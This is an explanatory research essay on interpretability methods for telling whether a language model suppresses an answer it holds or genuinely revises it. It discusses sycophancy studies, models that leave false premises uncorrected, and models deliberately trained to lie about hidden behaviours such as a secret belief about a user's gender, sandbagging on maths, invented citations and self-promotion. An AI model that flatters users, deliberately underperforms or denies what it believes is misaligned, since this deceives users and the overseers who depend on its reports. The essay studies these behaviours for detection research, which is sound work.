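In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register left the truth direction largely intact. Negation broke it, as did a change of dataset, even when both datasets were medical exams. A reading that holds up only within one set of questions may therefore depend on how that set was written, so it is worth testing the probe on a second source.

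### The cost of looking at every layer

The accident rate described earlier climbs quickly as a researcher checks more layers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, as in the letter-counting task, and each reading picks one at random. The right answer leads in any one reading with probability 1/3. The probability that it leads in at least one of five independent readings is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{211}{243} \approx 0.87$$

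With three options per question, a random guesser would appear to have known the right answer on 87% of questions after five readings and 98% after ten. With four options, the figure after five readings is still 76%.

Real layers are not independent, because each adds to the same residual stream. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with little loss. If all five readings were always identical, the probability would still be 1/3, or about 33%. The true probability is somewhere between 33% and 87%, and researchers have to estimate it from the data.

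Researchers can shuffle the labels to estimate how often the right answer would lead in at least one layer by chance. Each question keeps its whole sequence of readings, from the first layer to the last, but is paired with the right answer to another question. They count how often this borrowed answer leads in any layer, and repeat the shuffle many times. Because the sequences stay whole, the result reflects both the similarity between layers and any default preference for one option. With three options, if the borrowed answer led in at least one layer on 60% of questions, the layers would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent readings, since $1 - (2/3)^{2.3}$ is roughly 0.60.

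*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar control to probes, with ten shuffles spread over three training runs of each model. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, the shuffled probes' average accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected by chance, while the real probes reached nearly 100%.

A study of lost answers should shuffle answers only among questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer. Such a study uses only questions the model got wrong, so the right answer is never the one the model gave. An unrestricted shuffle would sometimes pair a question with the model's own answer to it, which nearly always leads by the last layer, and the control rate would be too high.

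A simpler solution is to choose a layer using half of the questions and report only that layer's results on the other half. Many probing studies, including the one by Haller and colleagues, instead report the best-performing layer for each model and probe. This is reasonable for showing what a probe can extract, but much less suitable for claiming that a model held a particular answer on a particular question.

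### Decodable, leading and confident

Reports of hidden knowledge often treat three different findings as one: that a researcher can decode the right answer from a state, that this answer ranks first among the candidates, and that the model assigns it high confidence. The invented readings below show how much these findings differ.

| Layer-20 reading | Canberra | Strongest rival | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
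| A | 0.002, ranked 14th | Sydney, 0.40 | A trained probe still picks out Canberra |
| B | 0.06, ranked 1st | Sydney, 0.05 | Canberra leads |
| C | 0.90, ranked 1st | Sydney, 0.04 | Canberra leads with high confidence |

In reading A, a probe can find the information, but "Canberra" is not a candidate answer in the sense used here. In reading B, "Canberra" is a candidate, but a tiny change would put "Sydney" ahead, and describing that change as the loss of a known answer would be misleading. Only reading C resembles being sure, provided the lens's probabilities can be trusted. Researchers can check those probabilities by collecting all readings near 0.90 and seeing whether about nine in ten are correct.

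The results in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are easy to overread in this way. They counted how often the right answer was among the top $k$ tokens in the model's final output. On factual questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and in the top five 57.9% of the time. Their more detailed results give lower top-five figures, from 37% for obscure subjects to 48% for popular ones. They conclude that models store much more knowledge than they express.

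Some of that gap is probably real, but the measure is lenient. It counts a token as correct if the token shares any three consecutive characters with the right answer, and no comparison shows how often this happens by chance. The problem is clearest with the top 100 tokens. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, answered 1.2% of the popular DBpedia questions correctly, yet by this measure its top 100 included the right answer for 75.3% of them. A list of a hundred plausible words will often include the right answer even when the model cannot distinguish it from the wrong ones.

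The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer. Tao and colleagues argue that this option masks correct answers. To test this, they excluded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. On the popular questions, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% in LLaMA3-70B, from 9.8% to 13.6% in LLaMA3-8B, and from 16.5% to 16.7% in Mistral 7B.

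LLaMA3-70B had some correct answers that it did not give. But 77% of its responses were still not correct after the change, so "unsure" was often a sensible reply. A model that withholds a weak guess because it was asked to be cautious is not hiding a known answer, even if the guess turns out to be right. A test for suppression should therefore consider the model's confidence in an answer as well as the answer's rank.

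### What would count as a pass

A convincing demonstration that the answer was present would meet four requirements, each aimed at a different mistake.

| Requirement | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| The same candidate leads across ordinary paraphrases | The reading follows the wording |
| It also does so on topics not used to train the probe or choose the layer | The probe has memorised, or the layer is a lucky find |
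| Two methods with different weaknesses agree on the same questions | One method misreads the layer |
| The rate exceeds that of a matched control | The layer has a default answer |

Suppose researchers take 300 letter-counting questions that a model wrongly answered with "1". They write five paraphrases of each question and choose in advance which layer to examine. They count the right answer as present only if it ranks first in at least four of the five paraphrases, both with a lens trained on general text and with a separate probe. With either method alone, random guessing would meet this requirement on only 4.5% of questions, compared with 87% if one paraphrase were enough.

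A layer with a fixed default would do much better than a random guesser. If it always favoured "2", it would favour the same answer in every paraphrase, and it would be right on half the questions if the true counts were evenly split between 2 and 3. Shuffling the right answers among the questions would leave its rate at 50%. If none of 1,000 shuffles exceeded 59%, a layer that was right 70% of the time with the unshuffled answers would pass, but one that was right 55% of the time would not.

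Passing the test would still not show that the model had the answer to any particular question. In this example, the real rate would be 70% if the layer held the right count for 40% of the questions and fell back on its default for the other 60%, getting half of those right. Of every 70 sightings, 40 would then reflect a count the layer held and 30 would be accidental. Higher confidence or a larger gap from the control would make individual sightings more trustworthy.

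A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the answer may be in a form that neither method can detect, or may be available only from the original wording. Failure removes the evidence for a suppressed answer but doesn't rule one out.

Even a clear pass could come from a copy of something in the prompt, or from the probe computing the answer itself from other information in the model. A pass also doesn't show why the answer changed. "Canberra" could be the leading answer at layer 20 in every paraphrase and by every method, and still be replaced because later layers incorporated better evidence, because the model was prompted to give a false reply, or because the model had learned to mislead that user.

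## Testing what causes the answer to change

Once a candidate answer passes the checks for presence in the middle layers, researchers can test what the change in later layers responds to. They measure how much different changes to the prompt shift the model's final preference between the two answers.

The *evidence effect* is how far that preference moves when the facts change and the pressure on the model stays the same. The *pressure effect* is how far it moves when the facts stay the same and the pressure changes, such as who is asking, what they want to hear or what is at stake. A revision should have a large evidence effect and a small pressure effect. In a suppression, pressure should change the output but not the middle-layer candidate.

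### A boiler inspection in four versions

Suppose a prompt contains an inspector's report on a boiler and asks whether the boiler passed. The report describes either a cracked valve or no faults, and the person asking is either a neutral clerk or a house seller who hopes it passed. The table gives invented values for the logit of "failed" minus the logit of "passed", so a positive number means the model gives "failed" a higher probability than "passed".

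| Report | Person asking | Layer 20 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked valve | Clerk | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cracked valve | Seller | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| No faults | Clerk | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| No faults | Seller | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Let $y$ stand for a number in the table, with subscripts for the report (valve $V$ or no faults $N$) and the person (clerk $C$ or seller $S$). Each effect is the average of two differences:

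$$\text{evidence effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{VC} - y_{NC}) + (y_{VS} - y_{NS})\big]$$

$$\text{pressure effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{VC} - y_{VS}) + (y_{NC} - y_{NS})\big]$$

At the final layer, the evidence effect is (8.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 6.0 and the pressure effect is (5.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 3.0. At layer 20, they are 4.0 and 0.2. The pressure effect is 5% of the evidence effect at layer 20 and 50% at the final layer. This ratio is safer to compare across layers than the raw effects, because the scale of the logits can differ from layer to layer.

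These numbers fit suppression. When the seller asks about the boiler with the cracked valve, the model answers "passed", although the middle layers favoured "failed" almost as strongly as they did for the clerk. If the model were revising, the final column would follow the report and hardly change with the person asking. Revision could still involve an override, for example if the middle layers favoured "passed" for every boiler until late layers incorporated the information about the cracked valve.

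This only works if the layer-20 reading changes with the report and isn't just a default. It also helps to separate the cases that are averaged together, because a suppressed answer can only show up where the seller's hopes conflict with the report. The hopes lower the preference by 5.0 in those cases and by only 1.0 when they agree with the report.

Pressure might also change the layer-20 numbers. In that case, the model may never have favoured "failed" when the seller asked, so the late layers would have had nothing to suppress.

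### Agreement with users, layer by layer

Sycophancy is a natural case for this test, because the user's stated opinion supplies the pressure. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on MMLU questions. One version of each prompt contained only the question, and another began with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1%. Coincidence explains only a small part of this agreement, since a model that gets 64% of four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly would pick any particular wrong option 12% of the time without hearing an opinion.

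To find where the opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, they scored an option $x$ by where its logit $l_x$ fell between the lowest and the highest of the four:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{l_x - \min_k l_k}{\max_k l_k - \min_k l_k}$$

The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0, however small the gap between them, so a high score does not mean the model is confident. In Llama's first ten layers, the right answer and the user's answer had similar scores with or without the opinion. The scores for the two versions of the prompt diverged at about layers 16 to 19 of 32, where the right answer moved ahead without the opinion and the user's answer moved ahead with it. In Qwen, this happened at about layer 22 of 28.

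In these curves, the right answer never became a strong preference at any layer when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, as Wang and colleagues point out. The opinion seems to have kept the right answer from taking the lead, although their paper's title suggests that the models reached the truth and then lost it. The middle-layer candidate was not stable, so the result doesn't fit suppression as defined here. However, the curves are averages over many questions and could hide a minority in which the right answer led and then lost.

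Wang and colleagues also patched states between the two versions at the layer where the decoded predictions differed most, which in Llama was the last layer, 32. Putting the state from the plain question into the run with the opinion cut agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But the last layer's state determines the output, so the swap mostly gives each run the other's answer. The 47% is close to the 46 to 49% agreement Llama showed when users stated both an opinion and their level of expertise. Patching at layers 16 to 19 would have shown more about where the opinion took effect.

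The study also covers only half of the two-by-two design. Wang and colleagues changed the opinion but never the evidence. They did not, for instance, add a textbook passage that supported one of the options, so they cannot compare the effect of the opinion with the effect of evidence.

### Testimony and pressure in the same sentence

A harder problem is that an opinion can be evidence as well as pressure. Someone who says "I believe the capital is Sydney" reveals what they would like to hear, but their testimony is also evidence about the answer. The mislabelled examples raised a similar difficulty, because they pushed the model towards a false label and also gave it information about the task.

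The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction for people in 1955. People yield to *normative influence* to avoid conflict and to *informational influence* because they think the other person may know better. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports signs of both in language models and argues that a model is likely to defer when it has no strong answer of its own.

Probability theory gives a standard for how far testimony should move a model. Suppose a question has four options, and a speaker picks the right one with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. When this speaker says "Sydney", the odds of Sydney against Canberra should grow by a factor of

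$$\frac{P(\text{says Sydney} \mid \text{Sydney is right})}{P(\text{says Sydney} \mid \text{Canberra is right})} = \frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A speaker who is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so the factor is 1. It is 3 for a speaker who is right half the time and 57 for one who is right 95% of the time. If a model starts with odds of 18 to 1 in favour of Canberra and the speaker who is right half the time says "Sydney", it should still favour Canberra by 6 to 1. If the speaker who is right 95% of the time says "Sydney", the model should favour Sydney by about 3 to 1. That switch would be a reasonable revision, even though the new answer is false. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar Bayesian standard to separate sycophancy from rational updating, and reports that sycophancy mostly adds to a model's errors when the model already updates too much.

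Researchers can separate the effects of testimony and pressure by varying the speaker's reliability and wishes independently. A wish often carries information, since someone who has bet on Sydney probably had a reason. Assigning the wish by chance can remove that information. For example, a user who drew "Sydney" out of a hat in an office sweepstake and wins money if it is right has a strong wish but no evidence. A user with a known record on such questions who doesn't care which city it is provides evidence without a wish.

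The next table shows invented results from such an experiment. The numbers are shifts towards Sydney, measured in logits, and the second column is the natural logarithm of the factor above.

| Speaker's accuracy | Shift the evidence justifies | Speaker indifferent | Speaker hoping for Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The indifferent speaker's column shows that this model responds to testimony by about the right amount. But it adds 2.0 whenever the speaker hopes the answer is Sydney, and that is the effect of pressure, separate from the effect of testimony.

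Some comparisons that look similar don't separate the effect of a source's reliability from that of social pressure. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that who holds a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) can matter more to a model than how informative the belief is. But experts and friends differ in both reliability and closeness. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) names factors that bear more directly on pressure, such as whether the answer is public, whether someone will evaluate it and whether the relationship will continue. It notes that few earlier designs deliberately manipulate these factors.

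### What models do when reliability varies

Wang and colleagues varied the speaker's expertise as well as the opinion. Users described themselves as anything from beginner to expert, or the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else with the same credentials. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the four instruction-tuned models agreed with the wrong opinion.

| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Third party, beginner | Third party, expert |
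|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 40 | 23 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 46 | 24 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 62 | 40 | 45 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78 | 78 | 51 | 61 |

All four models agreed more with a third-party expert than with a third-party beginner, as they should if they treat the opinion as testimony. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that expertise has no influence because the models do not represent it, although the results for the user fit that conclusion. The four models also agreed more with a user who claimed to be a beginner than with a third-party expert. This looks like an effect of pressure, but a model might also take "I believe the right answer is B" as a hint about which letter to output. The three models without instruction tuning showed no consistent rise in agreement with expertise for either the user or the third party.

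Newer models seem to give more weight to a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions the models had answered correctly. They added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option and changed only its source. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than either. They also adopted a source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

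Shapira and colleagues then kept the user's claim the same and varied the audience. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and a separate check confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it. This is evidence that the models were not agreeing in order to please a user who was watching.

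The test has two limits. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user, whoever the audience was. Also, a habit of agreement learned from human raters who rewarded it would continue even when no user was looking. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against tactical deception than against a conditioned response.

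Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure of ordinary updating, in which the model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion. That would make it a bad revision rather than a suppression. It is still unexplained why models give more weight to users than to neutral third parties. The cause could be pressure, or an assumption that people who ask a question tend to know something about it.

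Their results also show why the evidence effect needs measuring. In a set of questions where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a more credible source. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 resisted both sources most of the time, so its lower rate with users doesn't show that it is better at resisting pressure in particular. System prompts against sycophancy also made the models less responsive to good sources as well as to users. Zeroing a small set of weights that support sycophancy did the same in open models, though *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) links sycophancy to lying instead, through a circuit that the two share.

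### How much of the effect needs a speaker

Even the comparison between speakers can mislead, because models change some answers when there is no speaker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answer a question, then inserted some text and asked again. The table shows how often a correct answer turned into a wrong one.

| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
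|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same six lines from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same six lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The expert panel seems to have an effect of 69 percentage points compared with a request to double-check, but its effect is 13 points compared with the same lines attributed to no one. Part of those 13 points may come from treating the panel's answer as evidence, since experts are more likely to be right. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the rate. When Hu and Qu asserted an option that did not exist, models lost only 15.2% of their correct answers, so a few lines that look like an answer are not enough to make a model change its own.

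If a model changes its answer because a sentence not attributed to anyone is repeated six times, it is revising on poor evidence, not giving in to a person. To measure pressure from a person, researchers therefore need a baseline prompt that contains the same assertion without attributing it to anyone.

### Prompts that change what a model believes

The two-by-two design assumes that an experimenter can add pressure without changing the model's information. Smith and colleagues found this hard to guarantee. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation) stating that it was Qwen, a rival model. They hoped Gemini would then lie about its identity, providing clear examples for testing lie detectors.

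Gemini went back to identifying as Gemini only after long questioning backed by convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the system prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie.

Role-play ended much more easily. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security incident from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture before assuring the president that the documents were safe. After such scenarios, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" and then asking it to describe itself almost always brought it back to its real identity. The same message worked when the system prompt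 was "Pretend you are Qwen", but usually failed when it was "You are Qwen".

Gemini may have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction and had a weaker effect. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a model could obey an instruction to pretend and still stop when asked. The effect also failed to appear with implausible identities, such as fictional characters and politicians, which is better evidence against the explanation. Four models rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK ones, and plausibility may determine whether a prompt changes a model's belief or only makes it play a role. Some of these observations are anecdotal, and other models may behave differently.

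A similar release test could help tell whether an override suppresses an answer or revises it. If a model says "Sydney" as part of a party game, "Canberra" should return as soon as someone ends the game. If the prompt instead states that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last year, "Sydney" should persist until someone supplies evidence against it. The answer in this second case is a revision because the prompt changed the facts available to the model.

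Persistence alone can't distinguish a changed belief from a suppressed one, because a model that was keeping up a lie would also persist in its answer. The middle layers provide a second check. If the prompt changed a belief, the leading candidate in the middle layers should change along with the output, whereas a suppressed answer should still be the leading candidate there. By this measure, the sycophantic runs that Wang and colleagues examined look more like changed beliefs than suppressed ones, if the models had beliefs about the questions at all.

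### Errors that a task request leaves uncorrected

Pressure can also come from an ordinary writing request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One was for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when given this request alone. In another version, the user said the text was for a literature review, asked for formal prose in a particular format, and told the model to keep to the outline. DeepSeek then wrote about the car's public debut in 2008.

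This design keeps testimony nearly constant, because the user makes the same false claim in both versions. Some of the added background makes the user seem more knowledgeable, as in "I teach this subject at university". But across six models, background alone raised the rate of full compliance by only 0.4 percentage points on average, while a length limit raised it by 8.9 points and an instruction discouraging extra comment raised it by 10.1. The difference therefore comes mostly from instructions unrelated to whether the claim is true, which makes it close to a pure pressure effect.

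The size of the effect depends on how failures are counted. Chen and colleagues report that eight models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims they had corrected in isolation, but they counted a claim as a failure if the model fully complied in any one of up to ten versions of the task. When they used a single version with all the components, full compliance ranged from 4% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60% in DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1's rate was 90% by the first method and 30% by the second.

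More pressure did not always produce more compliance. GPT-5.1 complied with 18% of the false claims when the user asked for no extra explanation, 61% when the user said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when the user wanted everything stated as fact without caveats. The rate dropped to 38% with an instruction to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, perhaps because this triggered refusal behavior learned in training. An experiment that used only the most extreme prompt would have underestimated the effect of ordinary ones.

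Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detected the errors. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal states at the words of the false claim were almost identical in the two versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The model's uncertainty about those words was also highly correlated between versions. But a model that had not detected the error would probably also encode the same words similarly in both versions. Showing that the model detected an error would require comparing a false claim with a true one, such as 2008 with 2012.

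Their steering experiment is more convincing. They averaged the difference between the model's states on isolated claims and on task requests over 30 separate pairs, then added the result at layer 11 during new task requests. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected, or at least questioned, 58% of 134 claims that it had not challenged before. So in many cases the model could produce a correction with the task request still in place. All 134 claims were false, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steered model would also dispute true ones. Its accuracy on exam questions fell from 78% to 61%, which suggests that the steering affected more than its willingness to correct.

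An uncorrected error counts as suppression only if the model had a correction available. The user asked about the car's features, and a model can describe those without ever working out when the car launched, in which case it had no answer to suppress. If the model did have a correction and dropped it because the user wanted no comments, that would count as suppression, because the user's wish is not evidence about the launch date.

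Many of the replies, those Chen and colleagues call suppressed, treated the false claim as established fact. They would have scored a reply that only left out the false date as a weak correction. Treating the claim as fact is worse for the user than an omission, but it doesn't make the behaviour concealment, because the instruction to add nothing explains it without any aim of keeping the user from learning the correct date.

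There is also little sign of a late override. In Qwen3.5-9B, the states just before the reply had already separated by the middle layers according to whether the model was about to correct the claim or comply. The extra instructions in the task requests could have caused some of that separation. It would be better to compare task requests that led to a correction with similar ones that did not.

If the user's wish for no comments were the only obstacle, the model should make most of the corrections once it has permission to comment. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to identify factual errors before starting the task. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected or questioned only about a fifth of the 134 claims. Either the user's other instructions still prevented corrections, or for many of these claims the model had no correction available until the steering vector triggered a search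 for one.

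## Testing whether the model uses the answer it does not give

A follow-up task could help show whether Qwen already had the corrections it didn't give. Suppose a model writes that the Tesla Model S launched in 2008, and then calculates that the car had been on sale for eight years by 2020. The calculation relies on the correct date, 2012, because 2008 would give twelve years.

Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the model relies on it in this way. Researchers can test for this reliance within a single forward pass by checking whether later layers compute anything from the candidate answer. They can also look for tasks in which the model acts on an answer that it denies elsewhere.

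### Steps towards another answer

In the PatchLens demonstration, "France" seemed to be a step towards "Paris". *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests whether a model uses such intermediate answers in much longer chains. Each question gives a starting entity and ten relations to follow in turn. The model is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times (here, six). The experimenters located the position where a probe could decode an intermediate entity. They replaced the state there with one from a chain that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. The new state steered the final answer.

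The control used states from chains that had reached the same entity by a different route. Replacing the whole state with one of these left the original answer unchanged in more than 98% of cases. The later steps therefore depended on which entity the model had reached and hardly at all on the route.

The model used these entities but didn't conceal them, since nobody had asked for them. Likewise, in off-by-one addition, the model uses the ordinary sum to compute the answer that replaces it. Evidence that the model uses a candidate answer within a forward pass shows that the candidate is more than a leftover trace, but it doesn't show why the model output something else.

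### What a transplanted state can do

Suppose a researcher copies a layer-20 state that decodes as "Canberra" into a neutral prompt, and the model outputs "Canberra". Later layers can evidently turn that state into an answer, but they may not have used it in the original run, where the model answered "Sydney".

The gap between what a state can do and what it normally does is wider when researchers train a method to choose which part of the state to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the state and is usually trained to produce the other run's answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the whole state, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself does. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a film review with "terrible" or "great". Copying the whole state just before the output changes the difference between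 the two words' logits as much as switching the reviews does, while copying only the direction DAS learned changes it three times as much.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole because other parts work against it. To a first approximation, the effects of the separate parts add up:

$$\text{effect of the direction} + \text{effect of the rest} \approx \text{effect of the whole state}$$

If the direction has an effect of 3 and the whole state an effect of 1, the rest of the state contributes about −2. The larger effect doesn't mean that DAS has isolated the sentiment more cleanly. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that DAS aimed at the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. DAS also had effects at places in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who relied on DAS at layer 20 could therefore wrongly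 report that the model uses "Canberra" there.

A transplant can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network in which one hidden unit tracks the input but has no connection to the output, and another is connected to the output but normally stays constant. Copying a direction that mixes the two makes the second unit vary with the first. One way to detect this is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and check whether copying the rest still works.

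Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models. The added units stay inactive on every test prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes the model outside its usual range. The researchers trained DAS on the altered models to switch their choice between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of route that were easier to detect, the added units supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100% of the cases where DAS succeeded.

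To catch these cases, Liu and Chen repeat an intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the decision disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. The check works well when individual neurons leave their normal range, but less reliably when only their combination is unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful ones on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

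### Changing the candidate in the ordinary run

To find out whether later layers use a candidate answer that the model overrides, researchers have to change that candidate during the same run. They can do this in the party game where every reply must be false. When asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", the model favours "no" at layer 20 but answers "yes".

The researcher replaces the whole layer-20 state at the answer position with a state from a run without the game. One replacement comes from a rewording of the same question and also favours "no". Another comes from the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and favours "yes". The possible results are:

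| What later layers do with the candidate | Output with the "no" state | Output with the "yes" state |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | Yes | No |
| Pass it on | No | Yes |
| Ignore it | Yes | Yes |

If the later layers reverse the candidate answer, the false answer depends on the true one. Transplanting the "no" state leaves the output unchanged, so the transplant itself does no damage. Changing the candidate does change the output. The replacement states have to come from outside the game because a state from inside it could already encode the decision to answer "yes".

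Revision would not normally produce this reversal, because late evidence for "yes" could outweigh an early "no" but wouldn't turn an early "yes" into a "no".

If the later layers pass the candidate on, the original state probably contained both the answer and the plan to reverse it, and the replacement removed the plan. The researcher should then try an earlier layer. If the output stays at "yes" with both states, the later layers don't depend on the candidate at this position, though they may be getting the same information from another position.

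A result from one question could be a coincidence, so the researcher would repeat the experiment with questions about many facts, half of them with "yes" as the true answer. Liu and Chen's check could then show whether any reversals depended on abnormal activity.

### A gender the model uses but denies knowing

A model's behavior in other tasks can also reveal what it holds to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of an automated job interviewer that relies on a candidate's race or gender but gives other reasons for its recommendations.

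In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models to behave similarly. One of their Gender Secret models, based on Qwen 3.6 27B, treats its user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" and "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente". When asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Before replying, it had written in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this.

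The denial would be accurate for an ordinary model, since nothing in the conversation reveals the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues call it a lie because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes.

They made 13 such models, of seven types, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One Gender Secret type assumes the user is a woman, and another assumes the user is a man. A third type deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a fourth invents citations in answers about AI safety. A fifth avoids helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, a sixth uncritically praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers, and a seventh subtly promotes itself over other models. All the models deny their behaviour when asked about it. The researchers left out a fourteenth model because it did not lie consistently enough.

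To train each model, Cooney and colleagues first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour. The prompt for the Gender Secret models stated the user's gender and told the model to tailor its answers to that gender but deny knowing it, even under pressure. The original Qwen model answered about 2,000 questions with this prompt, and another AI model made small edits to the answers. Cooney and colleagues then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the edited transcripts, including the written reasoning.

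The model therefore learned from examples both to write feminine endings and to deny knowing the gender. It might have learned these as two separate habits that don't depend on any belief.

### How the researchers checked for a belief

Cooney and colleagues made two checks. They first discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which was meant to ensure that the belief was present when the model denied it. In some earlier work, a model counts as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, but a model that relies on the user's gender in a translation may not retrieve it when asked about it directly.

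However, the researchers trained the model to produce the written reasoning, so it may not reflect the model's internal computation. They therefore also used new tasks in which the secret was relevant but nobody asked about it. In these tasks, the Gender Secret models based on Qwen 3.5 made the intended assumption 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 made it 78% of the time. On 94% of new questions, including problems disguised as hedge-fund interview puzzles, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

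These results make two narrow habits a less likely explanation. But the figures for gender include cases where the assumption appeared only in the written reasoning, so it may have affected a smaller share of the replies. The choice of task also matters because French often uses the masculine when the speaker's gender is unknown, which makes "je suis allé" weaker evidence of a secret than "je suis allée".

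A stronger test would show that the same internal state causes both behaviours. Researchers could look for a state that switches the French endings from feminine to masculine when altered, then alter it in the same way while the model answers the direct question. The final answer would not reveal a change, since the model would deny knowing the user's gender in either case. The written reasoning might reveal one, if it now described the user as a man.

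### Earlier models that may have had no secret

Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of such models with publicly available weights, and in every family they found too little evidence of what the models believed to support confident claims about lying.

For three of the families, the original researchers checked only that the model behaved as intended. In one, the model underperforms unless the prompt contains a password, and it could do so without working out the correct answer. In another, the model gives hints about a secret word that it never says. The word is also absent from the training data, but the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

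The strongest evidence came from an earlier set of models that kept a secret about their user's gender and had acted on it in tasks outside their training. But in Cooney and colleagues' own tests, an earlier model trained to assume that its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Many of the earlier models came from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't report reliably on itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four behaviours it had never been trained to show. Depending on the behaviour, it falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models. A confession from Llama is therefore weak evidence that it had a secret, and a detector that relies on its confessions is unreliable for the same reason.

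### What the lie detectors found

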